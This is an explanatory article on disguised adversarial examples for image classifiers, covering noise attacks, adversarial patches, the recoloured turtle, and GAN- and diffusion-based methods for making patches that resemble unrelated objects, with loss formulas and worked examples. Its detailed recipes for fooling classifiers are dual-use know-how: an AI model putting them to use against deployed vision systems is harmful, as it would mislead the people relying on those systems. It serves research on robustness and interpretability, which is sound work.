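# Disguised adversarial examples: images that look like one thing to people and another to a classifier

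## What is a disguised adversarial example?

A disguised adversarial example is an image in which something people can see and name causes an image classifier to give a wrong answer, even though that thing does not resemble the answer. For example, pasting a traffic light into a certain photograph of a bee causes a widely used classifier to label the image a fly, while people see a bee and a traffic light. Research on adversarial examples has mostly dealt with changes that people can barely see or cannot see at all. Researchers build disguised examples to learn how an attacker could mislead a classifier and to find out which visible things a classifier wrongly associates with which answers.

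### What a classifier outputs, and what counts as a mistake

An image classifier takes a picture as a grid of numbers and returns a probability for every class on a fixed list. The class with the highest probability is its answer, and researchers usually call that probability the classifier's confidence. Much of the research uses neural networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes, including bees, toasters and five kinds of turtle.

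ImageNet gives each picture one true label, even if the picture shows several things. Brown, Mané and colleagues suggest in *Adversarial Patch* (2017) that networks therefore learn to detect the most salient item in the frame. That would explain why one conspicuous patch added to an image can outweigh everything around it.

An adversarial example is an input that someone makes or chooses so that a model gives an answer people would call wrong. The definition includes the human answer because the model's answer is judged against it. In the bee picture, the source class is "bee", which is what the original image shows. The target class is "fly", the answer the attacker wants. The disguise class is "traffic light", which is what the added feature looks like to people. The victim classifier is the network under attack.

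### How attacks differ

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the wrong answer the attacker chose beforehand. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) describes the standard targeted attack as a search for the altered image $x'$ that maximizes $\log P(y_t \mid x')$ while $\|x' - x\|_p < \epsilon$, where $x$ is the original image and $y_t$ is the target class. The inequality keeps the altered image within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original, and attacks that obey such a limit are called norm-bounded. When $p$ is infinity, the distance is the largest change to any single pixel value.

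Most early attacks were single-image attacks, in which the attacker computed a new change for every picture. A universal attack uses one change for all pictures. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) computed one faint pattern for each of six networks of the time and added it to the 50,000 pictures of an ImageNet validation set. The patterns changed no pixel value by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, but they changed the networks' answers on 77.8% to 93.7% of the pictures. These patterns were universal but untargeted, since any change of answer counted as a success.

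Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model and can compute its gradient, which shows how the output would shift if any number in the input changed slightly. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes a common workaround, which is to train a substitute model that imitates the target, attack the substitute, and hope the result also fools the target. Attacks have often transferred between models. For example, the pattern that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed for one network, VGG-19, changed more than half of the answers given by each of the other five networks. The American standards institute NIST (2025) still sorts attacks on a model's inputs under white-box and black-box headings.

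### Four ways to get a wrong answer

The oldest and most studied family is imperceptible noise. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a hardly perceptible change could make a network misclassify an image, and that the same change could mislead a second network trained on different data. The best-known illustration comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*: a picture of a panda that, after a tiny addition, a network called GoogLeNet labels a gibbon. Their recipe takes one step,

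$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)),$$

where $J$ measures how badly the network with parameters $\theta$ does on image $x$ with label $y$. Every pixel value moves by the same small amount $\epsilon$, up or down, in whichever direction increases the error. For the panda $\epsilon$ was 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

Such a small change can matter because an image has so many pixels. Suppose that a model simply multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size $m$ and there are $n$ input values, moving each value by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction shifts the total by $\epsilon m n$. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with $\epsilon = 0.007$ and an invented average weight size of 0.01, the total shifts by about 10.5. Random noise of the same strength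 mostly cancels out. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks behave linearly enough for this reasoning to apply to them. Theorists are still studying the phenomenon, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

An adversarial patch is visible to people. Brown and colleagues replaced a small region of an image and optimised its contents over many random pictures, positions, sizes and rotations, so that the patch would work almost anywhere. When they photographed a banana and a notebook on a table, the network VGG16 classified the image as "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed sticker of the patch beside the banana, it classified the image as "toaster" with 99% confidence. As a control, they inserted a picture of a real toaster, which was far less effective than the optimised patches. The review *Adversarial Examples in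 Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the patch does not look like a real object. Brown and colleagues also tried a version with tie-dye colours and a peace sign, which kept much of its effectiveness, so the distinction between a bare patch and a disguised one was unclear from the start.

The visible part of a disguised feature looks like something in particular. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) used a network that generates realistic images to produce patches that would make a classifier label a bee as a fly. Coloured circles kept appearing in the patches, so the researchers guessed that an ordinary object with coloured circles might have the same effect. When they pasted a traffic light into a photograph of a bee, the classifier, a standard network called ResNet-50, went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% in "fly".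 This is a rather clean example because the researchers chose an existing object as the feature and didn't optimise its pixels.

Some photographs fool a classifier without being altered. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected 7,500 of them in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. For dragonflies, they downloaded 81,413 photographs and removed any that ResNet-50 models classified correctly or gave more than 15% confidence to the right class, which left 8,925. They filtered these for variety, which left 1,452, and then chose 80 clear pictures by hand. Across the whole collection, they estimated human accuracy at about 90%, while DenseNet-121, a common network at the time, scored about 2%. Pictures of one swimming alligator were classified as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. These results are for networks from 2019, and Hendrycks and colleagues thought better architectures were a promising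 way to improve them.

### The turtle and the rifle

Athalye and colleagues produced a stranger object, a plastic turtle that a classifier takes for a rifle from nearly every side. They left its shape alone and changed only the colours on its surface. At each step of the optimisation, software rendered the turtle at random angles and distances and under varied lighting, and the researchers adjusted the colours so that the classifier's confidence in "rifle" rose on average over all these views. A penalty on visible colour change held the alteration down. In symbols, they maximised

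$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(y_t \mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d(t(x'), t(x))\right],$$

where $t$ is one randomly drawn view, $d$ the visible difference between the altered and the original turtle in that view, and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty. They had picked "rifle" at random from the list of classes.

Then they printed the turtle in colour and took 100 photographs while walking around it. The classifier reported a rifle in 82% of them, some other wrong class in 16% and a turtle in 2%. It correctly labelled every photograph of a print with the original colours. The other wrong answers for the altered print tended to be related to rifles, with "revolver" and "holster" the most frequent. Athalye and colleagues concede that some of their altered objects show noticeable changes, but judge that all remain recognisable.

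The table below compares the cases. The human columns give what a viewer would ordinarily say. These experiments did not measure human responses, apart from the estimate of accuracy on unmodified photographs.

| Case | What people call the whole image | What people call the altered part | What the classifier reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda with faint noise | Panda | They notice nothing | Gibbon |
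| Banana beside a sticker | Banana | A colourful sticker | Toaster |
| Bee with a traffic light | Bee | Traffic light | Fly |
| Unmodified alligator photographs | Alligator | There is none | Cliff, lynx, fox squirrel |
| Recoloured plastic turtle | Turtle | Surface colouring | Rifle |

### Two definitions

Casper and colleagues define a disguised attack as one that is "perceptible and resembling something other than the target class". Noise that people cannot see does not qualify. If the target class is "fly", a patch that looks like a fly does not qualify either, and the classifier would be partly right to answer "fly". The researchers therefore regard a patch as "arguably not adversarial" to the extent that it resembles its target. They wanted features that a person could describe, more than they wanted to deceive people, so that the person could learn what kind of realistic thing makes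 the network fail.

A different standard comes from work on unrestricted attacks, which have no limit on pixel distance. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, a framework for testing such attacks on human viewers, start from an image that has exactly one correct label and that the model classifies correctly. Without that starting point an attacker could take credit for an error the model was making anyway. They then require three things of the altered image $x'$:

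- **Label preserved.** The label that people most often give to $x'$ is the one they most often give to the original $x$.
- **Model fooled.** The model's answer for $x'$ differs from that label.
- **Alteration not noticed.** People rate how modified an image looks, and the average rating for altered images stays within a tolerance $\Delta$ of the average for originals: $|\mathbb{E}[R_H(x')] - \mathbb{E}[R_H(x)]| \le \Delta$. In their own study $\Delta$ was 0.2.

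The bee with the traffic light is a disguised adversarial example, but it would very probably fail the test that an alteration go unnoticed, because anyone can see that a traffic light does not belong on a photograph of a bee. In a disguised example, the original label must still be correct and the model must be fooled. If the attacker covered the bee completely, the picture would have a new subject and the original label would no longer be correct. The model's answer, "fly", counts as an error, whereas "traffic light" would have been a defensible description of something in the frame. An added object that suits the scene may go unnoticed, but Casper and colleagues' definition does not require this.

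The word "unrestricted" can be confusing because researchers define it differently. For Casper and colleagues, an unrestricted attack succeeds when the network's answer differs from that of a trusted judge, such as a person. SCOOTER also requires that people notice nothing, a stricter standard that none of the six attacks in its human tests met. Attacks on physical objects tend to fall between these two standards. Printing and photographing destroy fine noise, so attackers use visible, patch-like patterns instead. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the aim as "perceptible but not conspicuous".

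Some animals also fool others with visible features. Casper and colleagues were inspired by the ringlet butterfly, whose wings have eyespots that startle predators across many backgrounds and viewing conditions. They also cite the mimic octopus, which copies the banding of a sea snake but not its shape. ResNet-50 labels a photograph of one a sea snake. In their comparison of attack methods, they do not classify natural mimics as disguised, which is correct by their definition, because an eyespot looks like an eye to people as well as to predators.

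### The whole image and the inserted feature

What people call the whole image determines whether the classifier has made a mistake, and what they call the inserted feature determines whether the attack is disguised. An attack can meet one condition without the other. If a sticker that looked like a toaster were placed beside a banana, people might still call the scene a banana while the classifier labeled it a toaster, so the attack would succeed without being disguised. A well-drawn crane that filled most of a bee photograph would have the opposite problem, because people would recognize the crane but might then call the whole picture a crane.

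Casper and colleagues list the turtle as undisguised, though for the same reason it is easy to mistake for a disguised example. It is perceptible and looks nothing like a rifle, so it seems to fit the definition of a disguise exactly. They presumably call it undisguised because the part that Athalye and colleagues altered is a surface pattern, which people don't recognize as any particular thing.

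Experiments often use a network, rather than people, to judge both the disguise and the attack. When Casper and colleagues compared ways of making patches, they counted a disguise as successful if the victim network, shown the patch alone, did not report the target class. They measured the strength of the attack separately, by inserting each patch into 100 source images and averaging the network's confidence in the target. A patch can pass the disguise test on its own but look different once it is inserted. One of their patches, with "pufferfish" as its target, looks like a crane to the researchers, and the network also reports a crane when the patch fills the frame. But they noticed that its colours and patterning resemble a pufferfish's, and that shrinking the patch to fit into a photograph may blur the finer crane-like details and leave the pufferfish-like ones more prominent. They add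 that spotting traces of a pufferfish is a very different task for someone who already knows the target.

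## How can a patch be optimised to look like an unrelated object?

To make a disguised patch, an attacker needs a score that rises with the victim classifier's confidence in the target class and falls if the patch stops looking like some other recognisable object. The victim's output gives the first part of the score directly. The second part depends on human perception, but a person can't judge every trial image in an optimisation that runs for hundreds of steps, so researchers use other networks instead. A generator keeps the images fairly natural, and an auxiliary classifier estimates what a person would call them.

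### A generator that makes the whole image

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) combined the two in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, in an attack that involved no disguise. They wanted complete images that people would put in one class and a classifier would put in another. An attacker who changes a labelled photograph very slightly can assume that its label still holds, but a newly generated image has no label, so they needed a generator that would reliably produce the class they requested.

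They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator turns a set of random numbers, called the latent, into an image, and a discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones. Each improves by training against the other. In their version, the generator also receives a class label, and an auxiliary classifier learns to predict the labels of real and generated images. After training, the generator can take the label 7 and produce a different 7 for each new latent.

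The attack leaves the generator alone and searches for a latent $z$ that minimises

$$-\log f(y_t \mid x) + \lambda_1 R(z) - \lambda_2 \log c(y_s \mid x).$$

Here $x$ is the image that the generator makes from $z$ when given the source class $y_s$, $f$ is the victim, $c$ the auxiliary classifier and $y_t$ the target class. The first term, $-\log f$, is small when the victim is confident in the target. It is 0.11 at a confidence of 0.90 and 4.61 at 0.01. The middle term, $R(z)$, penalises each latent number only if it moves more than a small distance from a random starting value. Without this term, every search for a given class might end at the same image. The last term is low when the auxiliary classifier still assigns the image to the source class. Song and colleagues hoped that this classifier's errors would be fairly unrelated to the victim's, so that an image could fool the victim without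 fooling the auxiliary classifier.

On MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits, they turned off the auxiliary classifier by setting its weight $\lambda_2$ to zero, and relied on the generator to draw the digit they requested. They set the weight to 100 on house numbers (SVHN) and on celebrity faces labelled male or female (CelebA).

Five crowd workers then labelled each image, with an option for images that belonged to no class, and the majority decided. Two of the victim classifiers had certified defences, which prove for many individual images that no pixel change below a certain size can alter the answer. The stronger defence's proof showed that pixel changes of up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, could cause errors on at most 5.8% of digits. That classifier misclassified all the generated digits by design, and people gave 88.8% of them the intended label, though only 57.3% for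 the digit 1. The images that did not get the intended label were invalid as adversarial examples, because the classifier had not clearly made a mistake. As Song and colleagues point out, these results do not refute the proof, which covers only small changes to existing images.

Against adversarially trained networks, the attack succeeded 85.2% of the time on MNIST, 84.2% on house numbers and 91.1% on faces. A standard norm-bounded attack reached 10.4%, 59.9% and 20.5%, although that comparison is loose because the norm-bounded attacks were untargeted and had to stay small. However, workers shown a generated digit beside a real one picked out the generated digit 76.8% of the time for one certified victim network and 78.2% for the other, where guessing would give 50%. When norm-bounded attacks were made strong enough to succeed about as often, workers picked out the altered images in 92.9%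 and 87.6% of comparisons.

Song and colleagues argue that moving a latent can work because many small changes to it add up if the victim model's score responds to them roughly linearly. Goodfellow and colleagues had made the same argument for pixels.

The generator could still be at fault if it has drawn a bad 7. One argument against this is a proven bound for random linear functions with $m$ inputs and $n$ outputs. When every input moves by at most $\epsilon$, the bound on the average change in the outputs grows with $m$ and shrinks with $n$. A generator turns a few numbers into many pixels and a classifier turns many pixels into a few scores, so by this reasoning the generator should be less sensitive to small input changes. But the proof assumes that the weights are independent of one another, which is unlikely in a trained network, and the extension to nonlinear networks is a conjecture.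 The workers' votes are much better evidence that the generator is not at fault.

Later work found limits in the method. *AT-GAN* (2019) objects that an image can satisfy the auxiliary classifier without looking realistic to a person, which is why the human votes were necessary. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) reports that adversarial training quickly defends against the attack, because the generator never changes and the victim classifier can learn to handle the images it can produce. It also notes that the method needs a GAN with a built-in auxiliary classifier for larger datasets, and BigGAN, a generator for the much more varied images of ImageNet, has none.

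### Changing a generator's latent to make a patch

Casper and colleagues used BigGAN with separately trained classifiers. Song and colleagues' attack applies the auxiliary classifier to the whole image to help preserve the source class. The disguised attack instead applies it only to the inserted feature, enlarged to fill the frame, to help keep that feature from looking like the target.

A patch's pixels can be optimised directly, as Brown and colleagues did. A colour patch 56 pixels across has 9,408 values, and setting each one separately usually produces fine, busy patterns that fool the victim model but don't look like a recognisable object. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) describes the same problem in directly optimised patches, whose "aggressive texture" made them hard to print. Optimising the latent input of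 a generator instead changes shapes, colours and surfaces together, because the generator has learned which pixel values tend to occur together in photographs. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes a 2021 method by Hu and colleagues that takes this approach, searching the images a pretrained GAN can produce for natural-looking patches to use against object detectors.

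BigGAN generates an image through a series of blocks, each of which outputs a grid of numbers. Casper and colleagues added a learned change, $\delta$, to these outputs, and found that slightly changing the generator's inputs helped too. Changing the blocks' outputs gives the optimisation more freedom than choosing new inputs would. But the altered outputs may be unlike any that BigGAN produced in training, so using the generator makes a natural-looking patch more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

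They put the resulting feature into an image in three main ways.

- In a **patch attack**, the generator produces a square picture, which the program pastes into a photograph. The patch may cover one sixteenth of the image. In a photograph 224 pixels across, that is a square 56 pixels across.
- A **region attack** starts from a generated image. Partway through the generator, the program replaces a square block of the grid, through all its channels, with learned numbers. The remaining layers then turn the altered grid into a picture, so the new feature forms as part of the scene. The block covers one eighth of the grid and stays in the same place throughout the optimisation.
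- A **generalised patch** is a cut-out from a region attack. The program compares the altered picture with the original, blurs the map of differences and keeps the tenth of the pixels that changed most. The result can have any outline, and the attacker can paste it anywhere in another image.

A fourth kind, the channel attack, changes a quarter of the channels across the whole grid and mostly affects texture. Casper and colleagues struggled to make channel attacks universal, so they settled for ones that worked on any generated image of a single source class. Patch attacks generally succeeded best, and the main comparison of methods uses only those.

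### The loss for fooling the victim

For every kind of attack, Casper and colleagues looked for the change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\Big[L_{\text{x-ent}}\big(C(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\, y_{\text{targ}}\big) + L_{\text{reg}}\big(A(x,\delta,t,l)\big)\Big].$$

The function $A$ produces the attacked image from a source image $x$, the change $\delta$, a transformation $t$ and a position $l$. $C$ is the victim classifier. $L_{\text{x-ent}}$ is the cross-entropy to the target class, which here is $-\log$ of the target's probability, as in Song and colleagues. $L_{\text{reg}}$ is the regulariser, the part of the loss that makes the feature describable and disguised. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random draws of $x$, $t$ and $l$.

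In each step of a patch attack, the program samples photographs, transformations and positions. It generates the current patch, transforms it and pastes it into the photographs at those positions. It then passes the edited photographs to the victim model and computes the loss. Every operation between $\delta$ and the loss is differentiable, so the program can compute the gradient and move $\delta$ a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

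The average matters because the attacker has no control over $x$, $t$ or $l$. A patch that works only beside one bee, in one corner and under one light will have a high loss on most draws. The transformations for patches included colour shifts, blur, noise, rotation and changes of perspective, much as Athalye and colleagues varied the views of their turtle. If the attacker draws source images from a single class, the patch only has to work on that class. The patches that led to the traffic light, for example, only had to work on bees.

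This optimisation requires white-box access to the victim network. To test a black-box attack, Casper and colleagues optimised patches against seven other networks together and then tried them on a ResNet-50. Many failed, but a sizeable fraction gave the target class an average confidence above 0.1.

### Four terms for the disguise

A patch can minimise the attack loss by looking like the target, or like nothing at all. The regulariser makes both outcomes expensive:

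$$L_{\text{reg}} = \lambda_1 S + \lambda_2 F + \lambda_3 H - \lambda_4 X.$$

$S$ is the total variation, $F$ is a penalty from BigGAN's discriminator, $H$ is the entropy of the auxiliary classifier's output, and $X$ is the cross-entropy between that output and the target class. To compute $F$, $H$ and $X$, the program extracts the patch from the attacked image and resizes it. The four weights $\lambda$ set how much each term counts.

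Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row with the grey values 10, 10, 10, 200, 200 has a total variation of 190, while a row with 10, 200, 10, 200, 10 has 760. Penalising total variation discourages fine speckle but still permits clean edges. Without this penalty, the patch can fill with high-frequency patterns that affect the victim classifier but look meaningless to people. Casper and colleagues used the penalty in all their attacks, disguised or not.

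The discriminator supplies the realism term, which rises when the discriminator classifies the patch as fake. BigGAN's discriminator normally takes a class as well as an image, so here it receives an even mixture of all classes to avoid favouring one. Without this term, a smooth patch may satisfy the classifiers without looking like a photograph of anything. For example, a classifier might confidently label a stretch of grey feathers "crane" even though there is no bird.

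The entropy $H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability the auxiliary classifier gives to class $k$, measures how widely that probability is spread over the classes. It is zero when one class has all the probability. The auxiliary classifier gives most of the probability for a low-entropy patch to one class, though the patch may not look like that class to a person. Without this term, the search can produce a patch that mixes several classes, such as crane, kite and umbrella.

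The last term has a minus sign, so the loss falls as the auxiliary classifier assigns less probability to the target class. Without this term, the target itself may be the easiest recognisable object for the patch to resemble, so a patch optimised to be classified as "pufferfish" could become a picture of a pufferfish.

None of the four terms specifies which object the patch should look like, so training produced a crane without Casper and colleagues choosing one. This suits their purpose, since they wanted to discover which unexpected things mislead the network. It would be less useful to an attacker who needed a particular object to fit the scene.

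### Why the auxiliary classifiers were adversarially trained

Adversarial patterns can fool an ordinary auxiliary classifier, just as they can fool the victim. The optimisation could therefore lower the loss by adding a faint pattern that raises the auxiliary classifier's confidence in "crane", even though a person looking at the patch would see no crane.

Casper and colleagues found that adversarially trained classifiers led to patches that were easier to interpret, and used two such ResNet-50s for the entropy and target terms. Because these networks are trained to resist small pixel changes, the optimisation usually must make larger, more visible changes to alter their outputs. They also cite findings that adversarially trained networks tend to learn more interpretable representations and resemble the human visual system more closely. However, a network that resists faint noise can still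 classify a patch differently from people.

The victim could also serve as the auxiliary classifier. It would then have to output "pufferfish" when the patch sits in a scene and another label when the same patch fills the frame, so the attack could exploit only the change in size and surroundings. With a separate auxiliary classifier, the attack can also exploit differences between the two networks. If the auxiliary classifier labels images roughly as people do, those are the differences needed for a disguise. But the crane patch with pufferfish colours suggests that size still matters.

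### A worked example

Suppose the target is "pufferfish" and the auxiliary classifier gives three candidate patches the invented scores below. "Other" counts as a single class to keep the sums short, and logarithms are natural.

| Patch | Crane | Pufferfish | Other | Entropy | Cross-entropy to target | Entropy minus cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 3.00 | −2.48 |
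| B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.18 |

Patch A's entropy is $-(0.85 \log 0.85 + 0.05 \log 0.05 + 0.10 \log 0.10)$, or $0.14 + 0.15 + 0.23 = 0.52$. Its cross-entropy to the target is $-\log 0.05$, about 3.00.

With the entropy term alone, the optimisation would select patch C, which has the lowest entropy because it is almost certainly a pufferfish, the wrong object. Subtracting the cross-entropy barely changes C's score and lowers A's by 3.00, so with equal weights A has a much lower score than C. The target term needs only about a tenth of the entropy term's weight for A to beat C.

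The target term alone would also have chosen A from these patches, but the entropy term is needed in other cases. A patch D that scored 0.30 crane, 0.30 kite, 0.35 umbrella and 0.05 pufferfish would have the same cross-entropy to the target as A, 3.00, because that number depends only on the probability of "pufferfish". Its entropy would be 1.24, more than twice A's, so only the entropy term would separate A, a recognisable crane, from D, a muddle of crane, kite and umbrella.

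The sum also includes the attack loss. Suppose that in every photograph containing the patch, the victim's confidence in "pufferfish" is 0.60 for A and 0.90 for C. The attack losses are then 0.51 and 0.11. With a weight of 1 on both disguise terms, the total is −1.97 for A and 0.29 for C, so the optimisation favours A. With a weight of 0.1, the totals are 0.26 and 0.12, so it favours C, the undisguised pufferfish. The weights therefore determine how much attack strength is traded for a disguise.

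If the target term has a very heavy weight, the optimisation can keep lowering the probability of "pufferfish" long after a person would have stopped seeing one, at the expense of the other terms. This happens because halving the probability improves the target term by 0.69, whether the probability starts at 0.5 or at 0.0005.

### What happened when parts were removed

Casper and colleagues compared seven versions of the patch attack to find out which parts of the method mattered. In all seven, they started the patch from a generated picture, trained it under transformations and penalised total variation.

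| Version | Optimises | Realism term | Entropy term | Target term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Generator's latent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No generator | Pixels | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No realism term | Generator's latent | No | Yes | Yes |
| No entropy term | Generator's latent | Yes | No | Yes |
| No target term | Generator's latent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Generator only | Generator's latent | No | No | No |
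| Brown and colleagues' method | Pixels | No | No | No |

For each version, they chose target classes at random and made patches until 250 counted as disguised. They recorded the share of attempts that passed and measured the strength of each of the 250 patches over 100 source images. As a baseline, they used shrunken ordinary pictures of the target class as patches, and the classifier's average confidence in the target was only 0.0024. Crops from the centres of such pictures did no better, at 0.0018. A successful patch of this size must therefore do more than show the classifier a picture of the target.

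Some versions tended to do worse than another version on both disguise and attack strength. Brown and colleagues' pixel method was the worst at fooling the victim, despite having fewer constraints, and had the third-lowest rate of disguise. Among other versions, better disguises went along with weaker attacks, and the weights of the regulariser controlled the balance. Strength also varied a good deal within every version, largely because some randomly chosen targets were harder than others.

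The victim network, whose errors were under study, was also used to test whether the disguises worked. The test is also lenient, because a patch passes if the network's top label is anything other than the target. If the target is pufferfish, a patch scored 0.46 crane and 0.44 pufferfish would pass, and so would a patch that looked like nothing at all.

To estimate how realistic a person would find each patch, Casper and colleagues had Inception-v3, another ImageNet classifier, label it and used the classifier's confidence in that label. The full method and the version without the realism term scored highest. Removing the realism term probably did no visible harm because Inception's confidence reflects how recognisable a patch is, and even a crude drawing of a crane may be recognisable.

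Neither measurement involved human participants. Casper and colleagues looked at the patches and thought the full method gave the best disguises, but they call this a subjective judgement, and they knew the targets. They also noticed a "veneer-like resemblance" to ordinary objects in some of the pixel-level patches, left over from the generated picture each patch started as. The comparison may therefore slightly overstate how well the pixel method disguises its patches.

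Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) ran a related test with people in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They trained faults into a network, for example so that it would label any picture containing a fork a cicada. They then used nine methods to synthesise images that might reveal each fault, and asked 100 people per method to pick the cause from eight options. Latent perturbation was among the best methods, as was a new variant that retrains the generator and can then quickly produce many different patches. But no method's images led people to the right answer more than half the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

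The participants were looking for hidden causes, which is a different task from judging a disguise. Still, they answered the questions better and more consistently than CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. That is a reason to be wary of a disguise score that comes entirely from networks.

### The cost of combining goals

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that attacks generally succeed less often when the optimisation has to achieve several things at once, such as working on any image, surviving transformations and staying disguised. Such attacks also take longer to make and need more screening. For their test with printed patches, they made 100 and kept the ten with the highest average confidence. A low yield matters less to an attacker, who needs only one good patch, than to a defender who wants thousands of varied examples for adversarial training. The whole project took under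 400 hours of computing time, mostly on graphics processors that were already old, so computing time was not a great obstacle in 2022.

They say the generator sets the ultimate limit, because a patch can only be as convincing as the pictures the generator can make. A user study in *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) suggests how much this matters. Participants first saw examples of what counts as a natural-looking patch, then voted on patches made to fool object detectors. Hu and colleagues' GAN-made patches got 14.03% positive votes. The study's own patches, made with a diffusion model instead of a GAN, got 69.29%, and real images got 99.99%.

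## How do diffusion models hide an attack in a plausible scene?

Diffusion models make more convincing pictures than the GANs in the previous section. They also build a picture gradually, so an attacker can influence the whole scene as it forms instead of pasting a patch into a finished photograph.

### Steering a picture as it forms

Researchers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to photographs in many small steps until only noise remains, and training a network to predict the noise at any stage. To generate an image, a program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step until the picture is clean. The program can also steer the image toward a chosen class by computing the gradient of a classifier's confidence in that class at each step and using it to shift the picture slightly to raise the classifier's confidence.

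Most classifiers have never been trained on half-noised pictures, so the program gives them an estimate of the finished image instead. The picture at step $t$ is $x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where $x_0$ is the clean image, $\epsilon$ the noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ a number that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise increases. Substituting the network's noise prediction $\epsilon_\theta$ and solving for the clean image gives

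$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

For example, if $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.64, a pixel value of 0.70 and a predicted noise of 0.50 give an estimate of $(0.70 - 0.6 \times 0.50)/0.8 = 0.50$.

Steering towards a class doesn't necessarily make that class appear in the picture. In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) explain that classifier guidance was designed for classifiers trained on noisy images, which is a form of adversarial training. With an ordinary classifier, the result is typically a coherent picture of something else that the classifier still assigns to the requested class. They suspect this happens because almost every natural image has adversarial examples very close to it. The diffusion model pulls the picture towards natural images, the classifier pushes it towards the class, and the nearest image that satisfies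 both is a natural-looking one with a faint perturbation. In their illustration, pictures generated with and without guidance are almost the same. Simple guidance can therefore produce a plausible scene that contains the older, invisible kind of attack and no disguised object.

### Multiplying two densities

Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, described the contest between the classifier and the original meaning as a product of two probability densities. They started from the older formulation by Szegedy and colleagues, in which an attacker minimises a sum. One part, $\mathcal{D}$, measures the distance from the original image, and the other, $f$, measures how far the classifier is from giving the target label. Suppose that the attacker instead draws images at random, with a probability that falls exponentially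 as this sum rises. The exponential of a sum is a product, so

$$p_{\text{adv}}(x) \;\propto\; \underbrace{e^{-c f(x,\,y_{\text{targ}})}}_{p_{\text{vic}}} \;\times\; \underbrace{e^{-\mathcal{D}(x,\,x_{\text{ori}})}}_{p_{\text{dis}}}.$$

The "victim distribution" $p_{\text{vic}}$ gives higher probability to images that the classifier assigns the target label, and the "distance distribution" $p_{\text{dis}}$ gives higher probability to images close to the original, $x_{\text{ori}}$. The constant $c$ sets the relative weight of the classifier.

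If $\mathcal{D}$ is the squared pixel distance, $p_{\text{dis}}$ is a bell curve centred on the original image. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik replaced the bell curve with a diffusion model fine-tuned on the original. A picture can then differ from the original in most of its pixels and still have a high density, as long as it is a likely variation of the same scene under the model. Each denoising step normally draws the next picture from a bell curve with mean $\mu_\theta$ and covariance $\Sigma_\theta$. Multiplying this bell curve by the victim's factor moves the mean to approximately $\mu_\theta + \frac{c}{T}\Sigma_\theta g$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $g$ is the gradient towards the target label. This is classifier guidance, derived here from the original attack problem.

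When $p_{\text{dis}}$ dominates, the samples are near-copies of the original, and the classifier usually labels them correctly. When $p_{\text{vic}}$ dominates, they show whatever the classifier associates with the target. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik sampled handwritten digits from $p_{\text{vic}}$ alone. An ordinary classifier produced rather indistinct shapes, but an adversarially trained one produced clear digits of the target class. This is a problem for an attacker, because a classifier that is hard to fool can make the image actually look like the target. In their tests with a plain pixel distance, most attacked images of the digit 1 turned into the target digit.

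Suppose the original image shows a dog and the target is "ambulance". If $f$ is the cross-entropy, the victim's factor is the classifier's confidence in "ambulance" raised to the power $c$.

| Candidate | Relative $p_{\text{dis}}$ | Confidence in "ambulance" | Product, $c=0.1$ | Product, $c=1$ | Product, $c=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy of the dog picture | 1 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.010 | $10^{-40}$ |
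| Same dog, altered scene | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.047 | 0.025 | $4.8 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Picture of an ambulance | 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | $8.2 \times 10^{-7}$ |

The near-copy has the highest density at the lowest weight, the altered scene at the middle weight and the ambulance at the highest. Only the altered scene is a useful attack. The ambulance picture is not a valid adversarial image, because the classifier labels it correctly.

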